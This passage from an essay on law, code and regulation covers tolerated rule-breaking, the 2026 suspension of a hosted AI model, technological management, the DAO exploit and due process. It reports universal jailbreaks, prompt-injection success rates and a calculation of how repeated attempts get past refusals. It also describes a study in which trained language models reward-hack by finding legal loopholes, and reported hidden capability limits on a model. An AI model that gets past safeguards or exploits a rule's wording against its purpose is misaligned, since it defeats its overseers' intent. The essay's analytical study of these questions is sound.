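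No judge had ruled these copies illegal when Amazon deleted them. Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski warn that consumers' legal rights may disappear when sellers replace legal processes with automated enforcement. That danger was real here, but the outcome suggests that customer complaints can limit it. The wireless network made the deletion easy, but customers noticed at once and complained loudly, and Amazon changed its policy.

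### Why a legal system might want some breaches

The Orwell copies were probably unlawful, but Zittrain gives several reasons to hesitate about removing them. The most general starts from the fact that rules contain mistakes. A legislature may pass a bad law, a court may misread a good one, or a programmer may translate it badly into software. The US government once sponsored a service to help Iranians get round their government's internet filters. The service had its own filter against pornography, which blocked any site with "ass" in its address, including usembassy.state.gov, the State Department's site for its embassies.

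The next premise is that breaches help people find such mistakes. Copyright owners could have demanded the removal of every unauthorised clip on YouTube, but many held back because clips can also advertise a programme. Zittrain borrows Tim Wu's term "tolerated uses" for this. Undecided owners can wait and complain later if the clips do harm. Film companies at first opposed the video cassette recorder, but it later created a rental business that earned them substantial revenue.

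Perfect enforcement would remove this source of information. If software had blocked every clip from the start, the owners would never have learned that some helped them. If a court could delete every copy of a banned book, later judges and readers could not read it and decide the ban was wrong. Zittrain mentions *Ulysses* and *Candide*, which censors once banned.

The second premise, that a breach reveals a mistake, holds only if somebody who can change the rule finds out about the breach, and people who break rules usually try not to be noticed. The last step is too strong, because people can also complain about a rule they cannot break, as the Kindle's owners did. But those owners had lost a book they had been reading the day before. Customers who had never been able to buy it might not have known there was anything to complain about. The argument is therefore more convincing against preemption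 than against a specific injunction, which also normally follows a hearing.

Like Lessig with his missile crews, Zittrain also values enforcement by people because people can refuse. If a city relies on the owners of bars and restaurants to enforce a smoking ban, they can drag their feet when they think the ban is foolish. They could not do so if the city installed smoke detectors wired to a central office. Imperfect enforcement also leaves room for mercy, since a court can excuse someone who broke the law under duress. (A person who cannot break a rule also loses the moral choice to obey it, which is a separate objection.)

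### The people who bear the cost

Tolerated breaches can have victims. Zittrain accepts that few people would tolerate murder, and he lists leaked medical records, images of child abuse and nuclear weapon designs as material it might be best to eliminate. His copyright example works well partly because the owner, who bears the loss, also decides whether to tolerate it. When the police or a website do nothing about online harassment, they are tolerating harm to someone else, who has made no such decision.

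Discretion also tends to favour some people over others. Zittrain concedes that cameras at traffic lights may be fairer than police officers, because a driver cannot get special treatment because of race, wealth or gender. Where a city puts the cameras can still lead to unequal treatment. But cameras show that a legal system can detect breaches thoroughly and still allow exceptions. A camera only starts a case, and the driver can still explain in court that the light was broken or that an ambulance needed to pass.

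So there is a good case for leaving gaps in enforcement when a breach does little harm, when people disagree about whether the rule is right, and when the person harmed can object, but a poor one when a single breach could kill many people. AI developers' safeguards include rules of both kinds, from the health chatbot's limit on dosing advice to bans on helping anyone make a biological weapon.

### How a hosted model is tethered

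Zittrain thought his worries about appliances applied "with equal force" to software that people use over the internet. When such a service changes, its users may be unable to keep the old version. This is true of a hosted AI model, which the developer can retrain, restrict or withdraw for everyone at once. A Kindle, by contrast, held a copy of the book, and Amazon could reach that copy only when the device was connected.

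Two events in June 2026 involving Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, showed what this means in practice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported on 10 June that the company had reversed hidden limits on the model's capabilities after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A user who gets a worse answer than the model could have given may blame the question or assume that the model is not very good, whereas EchoStar's customers would have noticed at once if their recorders had stopped working.

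Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. The order took effect immediately. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) counts 19 days of suspension. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

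The order called for zoning by nationality, but Americans whom it did not cover lost access too. Lessig worried about this kind of excessive reach, although here it came from lacking an identity check rather than having one. The speed was also new. EchoStar resisted its order for almost five years, through two rounds of appeals, and its customers could record programmes throughout. Fable 5's users had no such time to object or find a replacement, although they could use the model again when the suspension ended.

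### How well trained safeguards hold

A developer can withdraw a hosted model completely, but it cannot ensure that a running model follows a norm in every case. Testers use "jailbreak" to mean a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works for many different requests.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. Some systems took them far longer than others. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, they needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model and more than 7 hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

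In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It sent them plainly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of the requests, and the American models complied with 8 percent. An independent check would be useful because a US agency was comparing American products with a foreign competitor's, but a gap that large is unlikely to be an artifact of the test.

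A related problem is that a model operating a computer for a user may read a web page in which a third party has hidden instructions. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 against such attacks and published the results in the model's system card, a report on safety tests released with the model in May 2025. The model resisted 71 percent of the attacks by itself and 89 percent with further safeguards.

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. The first is the time experts needed, the second is a failure rate under one known technique, and the third concerns attacks on the user rather than by the user. Developers have since replaced all of these models. But the safeguards failed some of the time in each test, and the amount of protection varied greatly with the model and the layers around it. A low reported failure rate therefore doesn't show that the safeguards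 will stop a determined person.

### Who gets through

A small calculation shows why persistence matters. Suppose that a safeguard stops 99 percent of attempts to obtain something it forbids, and that each attempt has the same independent chance of success. Someone who asks once has a 1 percent chance of getting it. Someone who tries *n* times succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 attempts this is about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a person who repeats a bad idea will keep failing, while one who learns from each refusal will improve and do better than the formula suggests.

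Developers can narrow the gap by adding a safety classifier. If it independently caught 90 percent of the forbidden answers that the model let through, 1 attempt in 1,000 would succeed, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 10 percent. In practice, the model and the classifier may well miss the same requests, so the improvement would be smaller. Developers can also monitor accounts, Zittrain's third form of enforcement. If the company closed an account after five suspicious requests, the person in the first example would have about a 5 percent chance of success before needing another account.

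Both measures burden people who have done nothing wrong. If the model and the classifier each wrongly stop 2 percent of permitted requests, and their mistakes are independent, nearly 4 percent of permitted requests will fail. A researcher who studies dangerous pathogens may send five requests that look suspicious in one morning.

Gaps in AI safeguards therefore do much less good than gaps in the law. A driver who speeds to a hospital can break the rule as easily as anyone else and explain why afterwards. A nurse with a good reason to ask about a dose will probably look elsewhere after one or two refusals. The people who get an answer are those with the time and skill to keep trying, which have little to do with having a good reason. A copyright owner may tolerate an unauthorized clip, but an AI developer usually treats a jailbreak as a fault to repair, even if the request was harmless and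 the refusal was the mistake.

Zittrain's argument omits one source of information that a hosted service has. The developer can record the requests that its safeguards block, so it could look for mistaken refusals without waiting for anybody to get round the safeguards. It could also let users appeal against refusals, or give verified nurses access to answers that other users cannot get. These measures would serve the purpose of imperfect enforcement better than random failures do, and they would not require a gap in the rules on weapons. But they depend on the developer wanting to find its mistakes, and a nurse who gives up after one refusal may leave no record of why she asked.

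Gaps in a model's safeguards can even lead to more complete enforcement. The government's order against Fable 5 appears to have depended on whether people could bypass the model's safeguards, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic replied that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad or universal jailbreak. Nobody could use the model for 19 days because of a dispute about what a few skilled people might be able to do, and it came back with additional safeguards.

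## When technology removes the choice to disobey

Zittrain valued some rule-breaking because it can reveal that a rule is mistaken. Perfect enforcement may also have a drawback when the rule is right, because people who cannot break a rule cannot choose to obey it. Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, has written about this since the early 2000s. He and other legal theorists disagree about whether a design that leaves people no choice still guides them as law does.

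### From cameras to golf carts

Techno-regulation is the deliberate use of technology to steer behaviour. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) places its methods on a spectrum from soft to hard. At the soft end, technology supports a rule that people can still break. A surveillance camera makes the police more likely to catch a thief, but it does not stop the theft. The hard end, which Brownsword calls technological management, limits what people can do in practice.

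One of his examples is a golf club that wants carts to stay on the path. The club can penalise golfers who drive off it, or it can use satellite positioning to keep the carts from leaving. The Belfry, an English golf resort, has adopted a version of the second approach. It added 80 electric carts that one person can control remotely, according to Golf Course Architecture's *‘Virtual cart paths’ at Belfry*.

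Governments face the same choice. In December 2018, someone flew a drone near Gatwick airport, and the airport closed for two days. The British government responded with a rule that extended the no-fly zone for drones around airports. Others wanted technology that would make it impossible to fly a drone there. Many places combine the two methods. An airport has rules about smoking and unattended bags, but its layout also forces passengers to go through security to reach the plane. Brownsword wants lawyers to study both methods together as a "regulatory environment", which he says they can do without conceding that code is law.

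His definition of technological management, quoted in William Lucy's *The Death of Law* (2022), also covers designs that remove people from an activity. A law can forbid drivers to use a phone at the wheel, while a car could disable the phone. A self-driving car would remove the driver, leaving nobody for that law to apply to.

Lucy uses speed limits to explain the attraction. To enforce a limit by rule, a government has to announce the limit and the penalty, then catch and punish drivers who speed. If cars cannot exceed the limit, the government does not need to do any of this. Manufacturers could even build such cars on their own initiative, without a legislative vote.

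### The argument from moral agency

The moral objection to such designs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Acting well means choosing the right act for a reason, not just happening to do it.
2. People can choose an act only if they could have done something else.
3. Technological management removes the alternative.
4. Therefore, the more technological management there is, the less room people have to act well.

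Lucy adds that agency, the capacity to decide and act, is like playing the piano in that people get better with practice and learn from their mistakes. He warns that if regulators relied on technological management everywhere, "agency may wither and die".

An obvious reply is that most rules exist to protect people, not to improve the character of those who might break them. A pedestrian killed by a speeding driver loses far more than the driver would lose in a car that could not speed. So other things matter besides acting well, though this doesn't refute the first premise. Lucy himself says cars that cannot speed and golf carts nobody can steal look like improvements.

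The reply is weaker when a design protects people from themselves. The US Department of Transportation once estimated that immobilising cars whose occupants had not fastened their seat belts would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Congress rejected the idea in 1974. Brownsword recounts that opponents complained of "big brotherism" and that Congress treated the private car as a private space. Someone who leaves a belt off mainly endangers themselves, so there is usually no other victim whose interests outweigh the loss of choice. Even so, 7,000 deaths a year is a lot to accept to preserve that choice.

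The second premise is doubtful because people can have good reasons for doing what they could not have avoided. The philosopher John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and gladly stays. Lucy also accepts that people may have good reasons for complying with a requirement they cannot break. A golfer who cares about the grass has the same reason to stay on the path in either kind of cart. But when the cart forces her to stay there, the club cannot distinguish her from a golfer who would otherwise have driven across the green, and she may not know which kind of golfer she is. She keeps her good motive but loses the chance to test it and to earn the club's trust, just as a child has no chance to become trustworthy if the parents always lock the biscuit tin.

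On the third premise, people have used locks to remove one another's options for as long as locks have existed, apparently without much harm to anyone's character. Brownsword agrees that locks are an early example but says today's tools are far more varied and sophisticated. A lock makes a target harder to reach. Newer designs can also disable the would-be wrongdoer, or automate an activity so that people play no part in it. These are mostly differences of degree, so an objection to all technological management would apply to locks too. The argument therefore has to be about how much technological management there is.

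The conclusion therefore depends on how much choice people still have elsewhere. A golfer whose cart keeps to the path can still choose whether to cheat on the scorecard. Lucy offers no evidence that people who face more technological constraints become worse at making decisions, and agency may not be a single skill like playing the piano. Someone who never has the chance to speed could still get plenty of practice at honesty. However, an official who assesses each device separately will find that it removes only a trivial choice, and may approve a hundred of them without considering their combined effect. The argument is a good reason to consider that effect, though a weak one for rejecting a particular safety device.

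### Whether a barrier can be a norm

Legal theorists call guidance normative if it concerns what people ought to do. A sign telling golfers to stay on the path is plainly normative, but theorists disagree about whether a cart that cannot leave the path is normative too.

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that technology has a normativity of its own. Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, explain that for her this includes any way a device invites, enforces, inhibits or prohibits behaviour, even if nobody deliberately imposed the constraint. She distinguishes technology that regulates behaviour from technology that constitutes it. A car that chimes until the driver fastens the seat belt only regulates, because the driver can ignore the noise, whereas a car that will not move until then is constitutive, because it rules out driving without a belt.

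Brownsword rejects this use of the word. He argues that legal rules set out what people ought to do, whereas hard technological management determines only what they can and cannot do. A designer who removes an option changes what is possible without creating a norm.

*From codex to code* (Acorroni, 2025) defends the idea of technological normativity by pointing out that lawyers already recognise norms that no legislature enacted, such as customary international law. But a state can break a custom, and other states can then criticise that state. Acorroni also quotes the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, who says that engaging with a norm means judging what one must do in a given situation. That definition seems to support Brownsword, because a golfer whose cart has stopped at the edge of the path has no such judgement to make.

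Ződi and Bódig take a third position, that guidance is normative only if people can still disobey it in practice. By that test, the old rule guided golfers normatively but the cart does not. The new arrangement instead guides the people responsible for setting where the carts may go. Ződi and Bódig therefore think it misleading to call technological management non-normative without saying for whom. They also reject Hildebrandt's idea of norms that nobody issued, because it ignores designers' intentions and duties.

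Their account usefully directs attention to the people who made the decision. It works best where the law tells designers what to do, as Congress did when it required the V-chip in televisions. It works less well when a golf club decides for itself where its carts may go and nobody else has expectations about it, because the club then has power over golfers but is subject to few norms itself. Unintended constraints are also harder to explain this way. Hildebrandt's broader concept easily covers Grimmelmann's example of a bug that locks a customer out of her bank account, but it is open to Kerr's complaint that a concept that broad would make physics law too.

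### Whether code will supersede law

Lucy predicts that law will die at least two decades before the 2061 centenary of *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart's classic account of law as a system of rules. By "law" he means the way modern courts judge people, which is to treat everyone as much the same, apply the same general standards to all and accept few excuses. In England, a driver who causes a crash cannot escape liability by showing that he had flu, had slept badly and was going through a divorce. Technological management makes such judgments unnecessary, and Lucy expects regulators to prefer it because it is cheaper and more effective.

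Lucy also sees signs of decline in the courts. The share of civil cases filed in US federal courts that ended in a trial fell from 15.2 percent in 1940 to 1.8 percent in 2002. This is weak evidence that code will replace law, because Lucy's own explanations include new rules of procedure and judges who encourage settlement, and parties who settle still bargain over what a court would probably award.

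*In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) offers a milder forecast, in which technological management becomes a significant instrument by that year but exists alongside legal, moral and social norms.

Ződi and Bódig call it "premature at best" to predict that technological management will take over completely. They argue that code seems so different from law because writers such as Lucy consider only part of modern law. Under criminal law, contract and tort, people mostly decide for themselves how to comply and are judged afterwards. But governments have also long issued detailed instructions, such as a requirement to install a certain type of fire alarm in a building. A programmer can turn many of these into a checklist or an algorithm, so regulation by code continues an older trend. The companies that own the technology also still depend on property and commercial law.

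Ződi and Bódig do not expect the change to go smoothly. Public authorities are often short of money and technical expertise, so they find it hard to resist software that is supposed to reduce the need for both. Large online platforms already control their users mainly through software. EU law requires platforms to give reasons for certain decisions and to handle complaints, but largely lets them decide how far free speech extends on their services. Ződi and Bódig concede that states may fail to keep a reasonable balance between code and other kinds of regulation.

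Lucy expected critics to say that human designers would remain responsible and could learn to respect other people's choices. He answered that machine learning may allow systems to manage people in ways that nobody can fully explain. Ződi and Bódig dismiss this as hypothetical. Language models have made it harder to dismiss, because developers cannot fully predict the dispositions they train. But a developer still chooses the training, releases the model and can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so there is still somebody to hold responsible.

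### Legal protection by design

Hildebrandt proposes "legal protection by design". She wants engineers to build technical systems so that people can still understand and contest what the systems do to them, including any interpretation of the law that a programmer has built in. This is different from designing a product to comply with the law.

Suppose a local law bans golf carts from a nature reserve beside the course, and software uses a map to stop each cart at the boundary. The cart complies with the law whether or not the golfer knows why it stopped. If the map were wrong, the cart might stop where she was entitled to drive, and the club might never hear about the mistake. Legal protection by design would require a way for her to find out which rule had stopped the cart and to challenge both the rule and the map.

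The two aims can also conflict, because a golfer who can override the limit when the map is wrong can still do so when it is right. Legal protection also depends on more than software. A button for reporting a wrong boundary is useless if nobody at the club reads the reports. Ződi and Bódig explain that EU rules on data protection by design also cover organisational matters, such as which employees may have the key to the server room.

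### Diver's requirements and the golf cart

The American philosopher Lon Fuller set out principles for legal rules, such as that they should be public, clear and reasonably stable. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asked whether such principles could apply where technology had replaced the rules. Diver (2022) develops requirements for the code itself in *Digisprudence*.

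Laurence Diver, a legal scholar and former web developer, points out that constitutions stop legislatures from imposing rules on citizens arbitrarily, but companies that regulate people through software face no such limits. He wants designers to check that their code is legitimate before they release it, and says illegitimate code should not be released, "full stop". Acorroni contrasts this with Lessig, who relied more on society and government to intervene afterwards.

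Each of Diver's requirements addresses a problem with regulation by code. Choice counters code's rigidity, transparency counters its opacity, delay counters its immediacy, and oversight counters the difficulty of changing it. Contestability applies to all of them. Diver focuses on blockchain applications and the Internet of Things (everyday objects connected to a network), which arguably includes the Belfry's carts. The table illustrates what the requirements might mean for a cart that keeps to the path.

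| Requirement | What the golf cart might need |
|---|---|
| Choice | An override, for instance to reach someone who has collapsed |
| Transparency of provenance | A notice saying that the club set the limit and who supplied the software |
| Transparency of purpose | A message saying that the club is protecting wet ground |
| Transparency of operation | A map that shows in advance where the cart will stop |
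| Delay | A warning and a gradual slowdown before it stops |
| Oversight | Someone with the authority to inspect and correct the map |
| Contestability | A way to complain, and a record of events that a court could examine |

The club could easily provide most of these. Choice is harder, because a cart with an override no longer makes it impossible to leave the path, which moves it towards the soft end of Brownsword's spectrum. If choice always required an override, legitimate code could hardly ever include technological management in the strict sense. A golf club could accept an override, record each use and ask the golfer about it later. But an override or a delay could defeat the purpose of a device that prevents fatal accidents, so its designers would have to rely more on transparency and oversight.

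### A model that refuses

Brownsword and Lucy developed these ideas before chatbots came into wide use, so how they apply to an AI model that refuses a request is a matter of interpretation. The clearest difference from the golf cart is that a refusal withholds help but does not block the act. If a chatbot will not write a threatening letter, the user can still write one. This difference shrinks as the task gets harder. A refusal almost blocks someone who could not write a computer virus alone, at least until they find another model that will help.

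A refusal often includes an explanation that the request is harmful or against the company's policy. Such a refusal sets out what users ought not to do as well as limiting what they can do, and they still have to decide whether to go ahead without help. It can therefore guide them normatively by Ződi and Bódig's test. The moral-agency argument is also weaker against such refusals than against the golf cart.

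Other parts of an AI service leave less choice. For example, the health chatbot cannot issue prescriptions because it lacks the permission, which is technological management in the strict sense. A cautious answer that omits information without any notice doesn't guide users either, because they may not know that anyone has made a decision about them.

Unlike the golf cart, a model can also respond to reasons, such as a nurse's explanation of why she is asking about a dose, much as a person with discretion can. But if a golfer persuades a steward to let her leave the path, the steward is answerable to the club, which can ask him to justify the exception and may change its rule as a result. A model is not answerable in this way, and its developer and operator may never learn that the conversation took place.

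The conversation can also distract users from the people responsible. McBride's *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* is about AI tools for lawyers, but its argument also applies to chatbot refusals. People may treat a technology as a "quasi-other", something like another person, and McBride cites research suggesting that they are more likely to do so if it can hold a conversation. McBride also warns that people who look only at a system's output lose sight of the engineers, companies and others who shaped it. A golfer whose cart has stopped will probably find a member of staff, whereas a user whose chatbot has refused may spend the time arguing with it. Legal protection by design would require a way for that user to reach someone at the company who can review the refusal and change the policy behind it.

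## When the literal operation of code is treated as binding

Legal protection by design would let people challenge what software does to them. Some blockchain users have instead agreed in advance to accept whatever a program does, so that nobody could ask a court to undo it. In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO tested this idea with about $160 million of its members' money.

### Agreements that run themselves

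A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, usually by moving digital money on a blockchain. Despite the name, it is not necessarily a legal contract. *The Limits of Code Deference* (Hinkes, 2021) describes smart contracts as instructions to computers, not legal agreements.

Smart contracts are usually compared to a vending machine, which hands over sweets when someone inserts $1.50, without either side needing a court. In *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, Grimmelmann (2019) explains that smart contracts respond to three worries about ordinary contracts: judges may disagree about what the words mean, someone may bribe or threaten a judge, and the losing party may hide the money. A program on a blockchain seems to address all three, because anyone can read it, many computers run it and check that they get the same result, and it controls the money directly.

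On the blockchain reading of "code is law", the parties have agreed to whatever the program permits. A smart contract cannot go wrong on this reading, because there is no separate agreement for the program to depart from. Hinkes calls attempts to bind people to a program's results in this way "code deference".

### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", consisted of smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain whose currency is called ether. It had no managers or employees. Members contributed ether and voted on which projects to fund. The DAO Wiki, a community-run page, records that the fund's 28-day creation period ended on 28 May 2016 and that the fund held about 11.7 million ether, worth roughly $162 million. More than 11,000 people had contributed, according to Law360's *Avoiding Smart Contract Conflicts Despite Ambiguity* (2020).

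To join The DAO, participants had to accept that its program contained all the terms of its creation and that no other document could add to them. If a description conflicted with what the program did, the terms, reproduced on the blog Financial Cryptography, provided that "The DAO's code controls".

On 17 June 2016 someone used a flaw in the program to withdraw 3,641,694 ether, about 31 percent of the fund. Estimates of the withdrawn ether's value range from $50 million to more than $60 million, partly because the price of ether was falling. The attacker could not spend it yet because the program had moved it to an offshoot of The DAO, where it had to stay for 27 days. The Ethereum Foundation (2016) used the delay to propose new software that would block any attempt to withdraw it from there.

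The next day, Morris (2016) reported an open letter from someone who claimed to be the attacker. The writer said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the program, quoted The DAO's terms in support, and warned that reversing the withdrawal would amount to seizure. Nobody proved who wrote the letter. CryptoCoinsNews reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thought its digital signature looked "shady". The cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX also noted that the writer had not signed it properly, but thought the argument might be right regardless of who made it.

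In July, a large majority of Ethereum's users adopted a version of the ledger that returned the money to the investors, a kind of change known as a hard fork. A minority refused and continued the old ledger under the name Ethereum Classic. The two ledgers share a history up to the fork, but the attacker kept the ether only on the old one. By September 2016, the currency on the old ledger was worth a total of $119 million, and the attacker reportedly still held about 5 percent of it, according to Fortune (2016).

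### How one balance paid out several times

The flaw was that the program sent departing members their share before reducing their recorded balance. On Ethereum, the recipient can be a program that runs as soon as the money arrives. The attacker's program used that moment to request the money again, before its recorded balance was reduced.

In this simplified example, the fund holds 100 ether and the attacker is entitled to 10.

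| Step | Attacker's recorded balance | Ether left in the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 10 | 100 |
| The attacker asks to withdraw, and the fund sends 10 | 10 | 90 |
| The attacker's program asks again, and the fund sends 10 | 10 | 80 |
| It asks a third time, and the fund sends 10 | 10 | 70 |
| It stops asking, and the fund reduces the balance | 0 | 70 |

The attacker leaves with 30 ether instead of 10. If the fund had reduced the balance before sending the money, the second request would have failed because the balance would have been zero.

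### Whether the members had agreed to it

The attacker's case can be set out as an argument:

1. Anyone could read the program before joining.
2. The members accepted terms that gave the program priority over any description of it.
3. The program allowed the withdrawal.
4. People who accept a program on such terms agree to everything it allows.
5. Therefore, the members had agreed to the withdrawal.

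The program was public, but even experts had not understood what it would do. According to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), the code had been reviewed by the designer of Solidity, the programming language it was written in. Programmers also knew about this type of flaw. Gerard recounts in *The DAO* that on 12 June, five days before the attack, Stephen Tual of Slock.it, the company behind The DAO's software, announced that the flaw put no DAO funds at risk. So the members can hardly have known about a feature that the specialists had missed. Ignorance alone may not release them from the code's terms, though, since the law often holds people to terms they have not read.

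It matters more that the attacker probably knew the members were mistaken. Courts in many legal systems can refuse to enforce a bargain when one side knew the other had misunderstood its terms. The open letter, if genuine, is evidence that the attacker knew this, because its writer claimed to have joined only after finding the feature.

Fraud is harder to show because it normally requires deception, and the attacker told nobody anything false. The program paid because its own record was out of date. This is like a bank customer withdrawing all their money at one counter, then hurrying to another before the first clerk has updated the ledger. The customer may not have lied to anyone, but the bank never agreed to pay twice.

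The terms were themselves a legal agreement, written in English. Financial Cryptography argues that The DAO needed one because, without it, nobody would have had a legal claim to the fund and anyone could have taken the money. The program therefore got its priority from an agreement outside the program. A court asked to enforce that agreement would apply contract law, including the law on mistake. It would also have to decide whether members who agreed that the program would override a website's description meant to let it defeat the purpose of the fund.

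The third premise uses "allowed" loosely. The program failed to prevent the withdrawal, as an unlocked door fails to prevent a burglary, but failing to prevent something is different from permitting it. The attacker answers that the terms removed this difference by making the program the only source of the members' obligations. But Ethereum's own software also allowed its users to adopt a new version of the ledger. The legal scholar Adam Kolber, whom Grimmelmann cites, points out that anyone who agreed to follow the code in this broad sense also agreed to the possibility of a hard fork. The attacker's argument for keeping the funds would therefore also justify the other users in taking them back.

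Grimmelmann also doubts that a program has a meaning independent of the people who run it. In Python 2.7, the expression 3/2 gives 1, because that version rounds down when dividing whole numbers. In Python 3.7, it gives 1.5. Neither result is inherently more correct, and programmers decide which version to use. The DAO's terms referred to code on "the Ethereum blockchain", and there was only one such blockchain when members accepted them. After the fork there were two, and the code could not determine which one the terms meant.

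The argument therefore fails at its fourth premise. It would be more convincing if the participants were experts who knew that programs contain flaws and accepted that risk in return for results that nobody can reopen. It is much less convincing for The DAO, because one of its promoters had just assured members that their money was safe.

### The case against undoing the withdrawal

By forking, the majority also broke the promise that nobody could change a recorded result, which had been much of Ethereum's appeal. Krawisz, in *Who Controls Ethereum?*, describes the minority as rejecting the idea that a governing body could alter the ledger retroactively. The minority's own account, Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, calls the fork a confiscation.

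The way users made the decision was also open to objection. Fortune reported complaints that influential supporters of the fork had invested in The DAO and stood to gain. A judge with money at stake in a case would normally have to step aside. The size of the loss probably mattered too. Thousands of people had a reason to rescue a fund this large, but someone who lost $500 through a similar bug could hardly expect users to change the ledger.

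The minority who stayed with the old version of Ethereum also had to make a choice. Myers observes in *“Code Is Law” Shall Be The Whole Of The Law* that once there were two versions, users had to decide which code counted as law. Leaving the ledger alone was easier to justify, however, because changing it required a judgement about who deserved the money, and Ethereum had no fair procedure for making one. Financial Cryptography recommended that Ethereum set up an arbitration system to settle such disputes.

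### How regulators and courts have responded

In a report of 25 July 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that The DAO's tokens were securities, the legal category that includes company shares. The DAO's community had published a disclaimer that the tokens were not an ownership stake in any company, but the SEC (2017) explained that the classification depends on the economic realities of a transaction, whatever terminology or technology the organisers use.

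Later ventures tried to obtain code deference with more careful legal agreements. Hinkes describes two that registered as companies in Delaware. Members of MetaCartel Ventures promised, as far as the law allowed, not to sue over a program's results, but their agreement treated "exceptional" results as errors to be handled through an internal procedure. The LAO's agreement treated whatever its software did as if a majority of members had approved it in writing. Hinkes doubts that such agreements can prevent lawsuits without major changes in the law, but he thinks they can discourage lawsuits by making it more expensive to sue and giving members a cheaper way to settle disputes.

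Hinkes also explains why a court may struggle to help someone who does sue. A judge can give orders only to people, and some smart contracts have no operator who can stop or change them. Even when someone can freeze the program, doing so may harm thousands of other users who are not parties to the case. Max Raskin, a legal scholar Hinkes cites, would have courts intervene only where a program's result is unconscionable or violates public policy.

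In December 2023 a French court considered an attack on Platypus Finance, a platform that ran on smart contracts. According to the lawyer Byrne in *In DeFi, code is not law; code is a source of law*, the court excused it as "white-hat", or well-intentioned, hacking. American prosecutors were then treating what Byrne considered the same kind of conduct, on the platform Mango Markets, as a federal crime.

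Neither case is a judicial endorsement of the idea that literal code is binding. If the French court had thought the program's permission settled the matter, it would not have needed to consider whether the hacker had an excuse. The American charges showed only what prosecutors believed they could prove. Byrne calls code a source of law but not law itself. He means that courts may consider how a program works and on what terms people use it, while still deciding the case by legal rules.

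### Trained models that exploit the wording of rules

AI researchers study a similar gap between what a rule rewards and what its designers wanted. If the score used in reinforcement learning measures the goal imperfectly, a model may learn to raise the score without achieving the goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a model may learn to write long or flattering answers because human raters prefer them.

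Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, asked whether such training also leads models to exploit laws and other social rules. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real rules that had been amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed those amendments and checked whether a model would rediscover the loopholes.

Researchers gave a language model the rules and the scoring system, and asked for a plan without telling it to look for loopholes. A second model converted the plan into actions, simulated the results and calculated a score. The training program then rewarded plans that scored well. After each round, the researchers added rules to close the loopholes the model had used, and any later plan that broke one of these rules received no reward.

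In one simulation, a traveller earned a point for every dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for reaching the destination. The trained model proposed buying a cheaper ticket to a city beyond the destination and getting off at the connection. It also advised leaving the frequent-flyer account off the booking and taking only hand luggage, because the airline would send a checked bag to the final stop. The plan exploited loopholes that nine of the ten real amendments had closed.

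Across the 32 real rule systems, the trained model found 61 percent of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20 delayed its first success but did not stop it from finding most of the loopholes. The model almost never refused to produce plans that used loopholes, although it often refused when the researchers asked it for loopholes directly. When they asked it to judge its own plans, it recognised only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative.

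The study is weaker evidence that training creates this ability. When the researchers sampled many plans from the untrained model instead, the plans contained 54 percent of the real loopholes. Some of these loopholes were probably in its pretraining data, since travellers have long discussed hidden-city tickets online. In 20 systems set in invented worlds, where memory would help less, the untrained model found 61 percent of the planted loopholes, while a model trained on those systems found only 52 percent. But a model trained on the real rules did better on the invented systems, which suggests it had learned something general. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real economic damage, and they did not test the leading commercial models.

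Like The DAO's attacker, the model met the literal conditions for a reward while defeating their purpose. But people could ask the attacker to justify the withdrawal, and the letter gave a justification based on consent. Training requires no justification, because the program reinforces any plan that scores well, whether or not anybody would defend it.

The loopholes in the simulations were also harder to close than The DAO's. A programmer could have fixed The DAO's flaw by reversing two steps. In the simulations, many of the new rules prohibited only the visible form of a trick, and the model learned to comply with their wording while still using it. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check the actual effects of a model's plans and have independent experts review the plans, instead of relying on the score.

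## Fair procedure when software decides about people

Unlike the DAO's investors, who chose to join a fund run by a program, people who need food stamps or medical insurance from the state cannot choose how it decides their claims. Governments have handed many of these decisions to software. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron asked what fair procedure requires in such cases. Due process is the American constitutional principle that a government must act fairly before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property, which can include welfare benefits. The government must normally tell people what it intends to do and why, and give them a chance to answer. Citron uses "technological due process" for procedures that would protect people in the same way when a computer makes or recommends the decision.

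### General rules and individual cases

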